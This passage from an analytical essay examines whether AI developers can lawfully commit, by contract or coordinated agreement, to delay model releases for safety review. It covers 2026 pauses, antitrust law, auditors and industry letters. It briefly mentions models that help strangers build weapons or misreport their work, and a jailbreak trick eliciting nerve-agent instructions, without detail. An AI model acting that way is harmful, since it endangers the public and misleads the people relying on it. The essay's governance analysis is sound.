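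OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is evidence of restraint. But customers who hand work to a model also want an accurate account of what it did, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model. A harder test of restraint would be a model that worked very well for paying customers but also helped strangers build weapons.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei called the delays costly and said no particular security or safety risk had caused the six-week delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, in effect a short standstill on internal deployment.

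A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. By the end of November it had slowed down on its own, at least partly, even though it had shareholders to answer to after its shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic's size may help explain this. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that cut its value by a tenth would cost its shareholders $130 million on average, which is more than the $72 million D expects to pay P. A very valuable developer that takes this risk seriously may therefore have a stronger reason to wait than its contracts give it.

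All of these delays also came after the summer's incidents, when the companies were under unusual scrutiny, and in each case the developer decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy didn't require it. It is just as free to end such a pause. P's contract would matter most when the developer thought it had waited long enough and P disagreed.

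### Who needs whom?

On the invented figures, D might never sign, because P is worth $60 million a year more to D than the next distributor, while one 30-day delay costs D $300 million. D would choose the other distributor unless the review took much less time, P paid for it, or every distributor asked for the same thing. D might also agree if it valued the extra safety, or if its own customers or a regulator expected a review.

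A real partner has to be much harder to replace. Anthropic's most important partners are probably its computing suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion by 2029 with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

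A supplier on this scale would have a fair chance of getting a review clause in its next contract if it asked for one. If Anthropic has to pay for the capacity whether or not it launches a model, the supplier would also lose less from a short delay than a distributor that earns money on each sale. But Anthropic warns investors that the major cloud providers compete with it through their own AI models. Anthropic would be reluctant to let any of them delay a launch, since a rival might object to a safe model.

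Investors have less leverage than one would expect from the amount they invest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. An investor that wanted a say over releases would need a separate contract.

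Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. They could leave to punish an unsafe release, but they may be more likely to leave for a better model. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent over three months in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A developer losing customers to better models will be less willing to promise a 65-day wait.

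Anthropic could still afford the wait. It had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, enough to pay SpaceXAI's full monthly rate for about three and a half years if it had no other bills. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that loss was on paper. As its share value rose, accounting rules required it to record a larger debt to investors whose loans convert into shares.

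The developer is vulnerable because it has promised to pay for computing power for years, while its customers have promised much less. A large customer could offer to buy a fixed amount for several years in return for a review clause. The commitment would have to be very large, since $1 billion would cover only about ten days of the SpaceXAI bill. A government or a group of big companies buying together might be able to commit enough.

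## Can competing developers lawfully agree to wait?

D would accept a 65-day review more readily if its rivals had to wait too. A contract among them all could require that, but it might violate US competition (antitrust) law. That law is less of a problem for D and P because a developer and its distributor mostly don't compete with each other.

### Why would D sign only if its rivals did?

Suppose D and a rival developer, E, each have a model ready and must choose between finishing a safety review and releasing early. The table gives their hypothetical profits in millions of dollars, after subtracting the accident costs each expects to bear.

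| | E waits | E releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **D waits** | D 500, E 500 | D 100, E 800 |
| **D releases early** | D 800, E 100 | D 300, E 300 |

If E waits, D earns $300 million more by releasing early. If E releases early, D earns $200 million more by doing the same. E faces the same choice, so both release early and earn $300 million each, although each would have earned $500 million if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

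D and E could change these incentives by each agreeing to pay the other for an early release. If payment were certain, any sum above $300 million would make waiting the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. As with P's damages, the sum would have to be larger if a court might refuse to award it.

Proof that their rivals are waiting may be enough to make some developers wait too. Suppose an early release would cost D $350 million in lost trust if customers could see that E had waited. D would then earn $450 million by releasing alone and $500 million by waiting alongside E. In June 2026 Anthropic described a similar position, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

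Without that proof, appeals to wait achieve little. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training. No laboratory paused, and he thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### How would coordinated pausing work?

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

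1. Evaluators test the leading models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
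5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

If E's model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, D would have to stop work on a similar model that had passed every test. This makes sense if D's model might gain the same ability after a few more weeks of training. It is also the step most likely to cause legal trouble, since D would be holding back its own product because of a competitor's product.

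Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, only two of which use contracts:

| Version | Is it a contract? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Nobody |
| Pausing agreement | Yes, among the developers | Any of the developers, if the agreement is lawful |
| Mutual auditor | Yes, but each developer signs separately with the same auditor | The auditor |
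| Pausing requirements | No. A law or regulation requires the pause | Usually a regulator or prosecutor |

An auditor would be a weak enforcer for the same reasons as an outside evaluator. D's contract with the auditor could give E the right to sue as well, but then D would in effect be making a promise to E, which the separate contracts were meant to avoid.

### Why might a joint delay be illegal?

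Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and only if the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The US Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. D and E would have a similar defence if D paused on its own and E then independently decided to do the same.

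If D and E signed a pausing agreement, they would lose that defence. The court would then have to choose between two ways of judging it. Under the rule of reason, which covers most agreements, a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually fall into this group.

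A joint delay can count as restricting output because customers would have fewer new models to choose from while it lasted. D and E could also keep charging for their old models without worrying that the other would soon launch a better one. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a pausing agreement as illegal per se.

The Supreme Court has made exceptions for unusual industries. In *NCAA v Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, it applied the rule of reason because teams have to agree on some rules before they have a game to sell. The Court still held the limits illegal. AI developers can sell models without agreeing on anything, so D and E would have a better chance arguing that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn them automatically.

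If an agreement to wait violates antitrust law, the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can bring civil cases. Customers who win normally receive three times their loss, so a pause that cost them $200 million could cost the developers $600 million.

An illegal agreement to pause would also be unenforceable. In *Kelly v Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sale was allegedly part of a plan to keep other onions off the market. The Supreme Court made him pay because the sale itself was lawful, but said courts would not enforce the very conduct the Sherman Act forbids. If waiting was the illegal part of D and E's agreement, neither could get a court order making the other wait.

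### Does it help that the delay is for safety?

The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend the ban by saying that competition was dangerous. D and E might lose on the same ground, even under the rule of reason.

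Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. Felstead has a fair point about the scale of the risk, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference may not be enough to sway a court.

David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, has a stronger reply, because judges could accept it without weighing safety against competition. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so promote competition. He relies on the ancillary restraints rule, which lets competitors accept a limit that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project.

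Suppose D and E tested each other's unreleased models for weapons knowledge. They could argue that neither would open its model to the other unless both promised to hold back their models until the tests were over. A two-week pause for testing would be much easier to defend than a general promise to develop AI more slowly. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence.

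### Would separate contracts with one auditor help?

In the mutual-auditor version, D promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help D argue that the rule of reason should apply. But he warns that the second half of the promise may still work like a joint restriction on output, because E's failure would take D's model off the market.

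Recent cases about hotel prices suggest that dealing separately with a shared supplier may not protect competitors from antitrust claims. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software. The casinos allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software private data, and mostly followed its recommendations, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas in 2025. An auditor that told every developer when to pause could closely resemble the casinos' software.

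D could reduce the risk by promising less:

> D will not release a Covered Model that fails a test in Annex A until the auditor confirms that it passes. The auditor will offer these terms to every developer. It will not tell D about other developers' prices, plans or release dates.

This clause depends only on D's own model, so it is closer to D's contract with P than to a pact with E. The auditor could publish a list of signatories, which would give D some evidence about E. But D would have no promise from E, and E could let its contract expire just before a launch. D could ask for the right to withdraw whenever E did, though that would help a plaintiff argue that the two contracts were one agreement.

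### Has OpenAI already promised to stop competing?

OpenAI's charter contains a promise that Felstead calls the Assist Clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements".

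OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing with a rival. But it would realistically need the rival's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks the resulting agreement might illegally restrict output. Much would depend on the terms. Lending the rival some safety researchers would carry less legal risk than promising to cancel OpenAI's next model.

Like Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators, the clause is probably not a contract. The charter also doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say how close to AGI one must be. If Anthropic announced next year that it met the description and OpenAI kept competing, Anthropic would have little basis for suing. OpenAI would need a detailed agreement to make the promise enforceable, and the more firmly that agreement required OpenAI to stop competing, the greater the antitrust problem would be.

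### What can competitors do under existing law?

D and E can share much safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for coordinating release dates. D could therefore warn E about a trick that gets models to explain how to make a nerve agent. But it should not add that it will postpone its launch to March, because E could use that to decide how long to delay its own.

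Several statutes go further, but none clearly covers a promise to wait:

- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** guarantees the rule of reason for contracts to carry out certain joint research. If the companies notify the authorities, it can also limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a member's products, so joint tests would probably qualify and a pause might not. Felstead suggests amending it to allow time-limited pauses for specific safety reasons.
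- **The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act** exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for "information or assistance" about the risks of advanced AI models. It is doubtful whether a promise to delay a launch would count as assistance.
- **Section 708 of the Defense Production Act** lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that help national defence, and gives the companies a defence to antitrust claims. It looks like the most promising of the three for a real pause, but D and E would need the president to agree that waiting helped national defence.

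D and E could also send their draft to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable letter would describe only the department's present intention, and states and customers could still sue. Asking would also draw the department's attention to their plan. But D and E would learn more from an answer about their actual clause than from general guidance, and they could ask before either delayed a release.

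General guidance is also out of date. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The old guidelines presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the companies' combined market share was no more than 20 percent, which would not have helped the largest AI developers much.

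### Would European law be more generous?

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and makes them void. But Article 101(3) allows such an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

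In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among competing washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings for buyers. D and E could argue that their own customers would share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, since they would be among its victims.

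D and E would find it harder to show that the restriction was necessary, since the Commission could ask why each company couldn't finish its own tests before launch. They would have to answer, with evidence, that neither would wait alone. The washing machine companies also gave up their worst products, whereas D and E would hold back their newest.

A badly designed safety agreement could be illegal. The Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. D and E should therefore agree only on a minimum amount of testing, and their contract should say that either can do more.

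### What did the companies ask for in 2026?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It later passed 1,200 signatures. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause, or for permission to agree on one.

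In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He accepted that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he wanted the US government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

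A waiver that covers conversations would not necessarily cover agreements, so D and E might be free to discuss a 65-day wait but still break the law by agreeing to it. Amodei's larger proposal would need a waiver that covered the limits themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that these could include limits on how much computing power companies use for training and how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

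OpenAI didn't think the companies needed to wait for an exemption. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Those discussions are consistent with Amodei's request if they covered test methods and incidents, but they would be much riskier if they covered launch dates.

Officials were mostly unenthusiastic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion, but the concern is reasonable. If the largest developers wrote the tests, they could make them too expensive for smaller rivals. Open membership and published tests would reduce that risk.

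Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. Mondaq reports that he offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern, and that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. But President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", so presidential approval under the Defense Production Act seems unlikely for now.

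Antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption too. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of specialists, the most common view was that the companies needed guidance rather than a new law. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition.

Four subscribers to AI services had already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also relied on the July letter and did not object to each company slowing down by itself.

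The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements. Praising a rival's idea is different from promising to delay a product, and the companies could use the same defence as the telephone companies in *Twombly*. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they would otherwise have had better models sooner. Legal 500 describes a case against Google that failed for a similar reason, because consumers had no evidence that its conduct had deprived them of better search engines. But the lawsuit came only six days after the essay, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to worry about the lawsuits a signed agreement might bring.

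In November Amodei outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves and rules to pace the most advanced development. This is closest to Alaga and Schuett's fourth version. If Congress required D and E to wait, each would be obeying the law and neither would need the other's promise. Congress would have to write the triggers and deadlines itself or authorize an agency to do so.
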